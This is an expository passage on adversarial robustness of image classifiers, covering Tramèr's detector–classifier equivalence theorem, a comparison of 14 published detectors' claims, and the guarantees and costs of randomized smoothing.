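The argument comes from coding theory. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111. The receiver can detect up to two errors, because it takes three to turn one valid message into the other. It can correct only one error, by choosing the nearer valid message. Clean images correspond to valid messages, and the adversarial perturbation to the errors.

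The classifier is impractical because its search is too large. With a detector that is robust at 8/255, the classifier has to search within 4/255 of a CIFAR-10 image. In whole pixel steps, each of the image's 3,072 values has up to nine options, so the number of candidates has more than 2,900 digits. Gradient descent can search faster, but it may miss the images the detector accepts, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

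The theorem also has a converse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can flag every image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. If the detector accepts both a clean image and a perturbed one up to ε away, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of each, so all three have the same label. This detector loses some clean accuracy, because it also flags clean images on which the classifier isn't robust.

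Both results need a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. They don't directly cover adversarial patches, where the attacker may change anything inside one small area of the picture.

### What published detectors were claiming

The theorem gives a way to build a robust classifier with no more training data than the detector needed. This goes further than showing that robust classifiers can exist, which people already believe because human vision seems to be one. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power. Adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 training images, but it is less accurate on new ones. Nobody knows how to close that gap by using more computing time when classifying an image.

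He therefore compared the claims for 14 published detectors with the best ordinary classifiers at half the distance. Most detector papers don't report robust accuracy, so he calculated a lower limit by subtracting three errors from 100%: the false positive rate, the share of adversarial examples missed, and the classifier's error on clean images. For one CIFAR-10 detector, the reported rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, which gives a lower limit of 56%.

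These are six of the comparisons:

| Detector | Dataset | Distance | Robust accuracy implied by the claims | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
| Yin, Kolouri and Rohde | CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.7 | At least 90% | 66% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |
| Log-odds test | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |
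| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | L∞, 26/255 | At least 7% | 5% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a better classifier than any researchers had built, yet none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Tramèr compares this to a warning sign of a mistaken proof described by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson: the method would yield a much stronger result that the paper never discusses.

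The claim that one MNIST detector withstood adaptive attacks with perturbations of L2 norm up to 8.9 could not be true, for a simpler reason. A norm of 8.9 is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace the picture with a real image of another digit.

Most of these papers had tested only a fixed set of attacks, so their figures apply to those attacks and not to the worst case. The theorem shows how surprising the claims would be if true, but it doesn't prove that any of them is false.

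Passing the check is only weak evidence that a detector is robust. The log-odds test passed because its claimed robustness was below the level of the best classifier, but logit matching still reduced its detection rate to zero.

Defenses with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem much better. A 2020 classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 4/255, and a later detector had 37% with changes of up to 8/255. With the limits doubled to 8/255 for the classifier and 16/255 for the detector, the accuracies were 33% and 32%. In these cases, being able to reject inputs let the defense handle changes about twice as large, which is consistent with the theorem, and added hardly anything more.

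### Randomized smoothing

One such guarantee comes from noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier f into a new one, g, by taking a vote. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, run f on each, and return the most common label:

g(x) = the class c that maximizes P( f(x + η) = c )

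Cao and Gong's region-based classifier used a similar vote without proving anything about it. Cohen and colleagues prove that g's label cannot change within a certain L2 distance of x. If the most common class has probability p_A under noise and no other class has more than p_B, that distance is

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Take σ = 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and suppose that 99% of the noisy copies get the same label. Then p_B is at most 1%, and since Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.326, R = 0.125 × 4.652, or about 0.58.

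The proof considers the least favorable classifier that agrees with the measured probabilities. For two classes, the question is which f would lose the most votes when the attacker moves the image by a distance d. Cohen and colleagues show that it is a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to the movement. For this classifier, the share of votes for the original class falls from p_A to

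Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ )

A class that starts with 99% of the votes keeps at least 91% at a distance of 0.25 and at least 63% at 0.50. This lower bound falls to 50% at 0.58, where the vote could change. No classifier with the same p_A keeps fewer votes than this.

A real network may be much more robust than this worst case, but nobody can certify a distance larger than R from the vote shares alone, because for any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same shares would change its label.

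The guarantee covers every perturbation shorter than R, however it was chosen, so it holds even against an attacker who knows f, σ and the voting procedure. The noise draws must be fresh, because the calculation treats them as independent of the image.

A certificate shows only that nearby images get the same label, not whether someone has tampered with the image. An attacker with a large enough budget could move an image far enough into the wrong class to get a large certified distance. If the attacker's budget is smaller than R, however, g must give the original image the same label as the received one, so tampering cannot have changed g's answer.

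### A noise test with a proof

Together, the certificate and the converse of Tramèr's theorem give a working noise test. The test labels each image by the vote and flags it unless its certified distance is at least some chosen distance r. If a clean image passes with the correct label, the same argument about the halfway point shows that no image less than 2r away can pass with a wrong label.

With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.5, an image passes only if it keeps its label on at least 97.7% of noisy copies. This test closely resembles the ones that attackers defeated, but it is claimed to stop only perturbations up to a limit that depends on the amount of noise. Here the limit is an L2 length of 1.0.

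Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 labeled 49% of test images correctly with a certified distance of at least 0.5. A detector built from it in this way would therefore have a guaranteed robust accuracy of about 49% against perturbations of length 1.0. This is lower than the figure of at least 67% implied by the claims for feature squeezing at the same distance, but better attacks cannot reduce it.

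The same mathematics shows that the noise in earlier detectors could have guaranteed little. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the method can certify an L2 distance of at most about 3.8σ with 99.9% confidence. Yu and colleagues used noise with σ = 0.1 on ImageNet, so stability under that noise could certify a distance of at most about 0.38. Their attacker could change every pixel value by 0.1, which on a 224 × 224 color image allows a distance of nearly 39, about 100 times as far.

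The usual L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 1.74. A certified classifier would need noise with a standard deviation σ of at least 0.46 to cover all of them. A detector has to cover only half that length, so it needs about half as much noise. Both amounts are very large for images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1.

### What the guarantee costs

More noise extends the certified distance but hides more of the picture. Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level for each distance on ImageNet:

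| L2 distance | Correct without an attack | Correct and certified at that distance | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

These accuracies date from 2019, and later methods have raised them. The distances are small for images of this size. A change with an L2 length of 1.0 can move one value from 0 to 255, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, it moves each value by less than one step.

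The base classifier also has to recognize noisy images. In high dimensions, the distribution of noisy images hardly overlaps with that of clean ones, so a network trained only on clean images may do badly on noisy ones. Cohen and colleagues therefore added noise of the same strength to the training images.

Certification also takes a lot of computing time. Certifying each image required 100,000 noisy copies, which took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet with a single graphics card. Predicting a label without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 copies, and accuracy was 65%.

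Because the vote is a sample, the procedure can also make mistakes. Cohen and colleagues limited the chance of a false certificate to 0.1% per run. When the vote is too close, the procedure gives no label, which happened for 12% of ImageNet pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker could make the system refuse to answer often by altering images so that the vote is nearly tied. The guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it only rules out wrong labels within the certified distance.

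Defenses without a proof can have much higher reported figures at larger budgets. In 2026, for example, Ye and colleagues reported 76.1% on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. Their method raised accuracy under attack from 23.2% to 46.2% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and from 15.4% to 35.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200.

These results are empirical, so a stronger attack could lower them. Ye and colleagues also add Gaussian noise, but they classify a single noisy copy instead of taking a vote. Their main setting is σ = 0.1. A vote with that much noise could certify an L2 distance of at most 0.38, far less than the 1.74 that the budget allows.

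By the converse of Tramèr's theorem, an accuracy of 76.1% at 8/255 would imply an equally accurate, though impractically slow, detector at 16/255. The certified detector in his comparison had 32% accuracy at that distance. The gap is large enough to justify a careful search for better attacks, but it doesn't show that the newer 76.1% result is wrong, since proofs usually underestimate robustness.

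In one of Ye and colleagues' experiments, most of the measured protection depended on the noise. Without the final filter, their trained network was 70.0% accurate under attack. When they switched off the noise at test time, its accuracy under attack fell to 37.4%, below that of the original network, while its accuracy on clean images hardly changed, at 81.9%.
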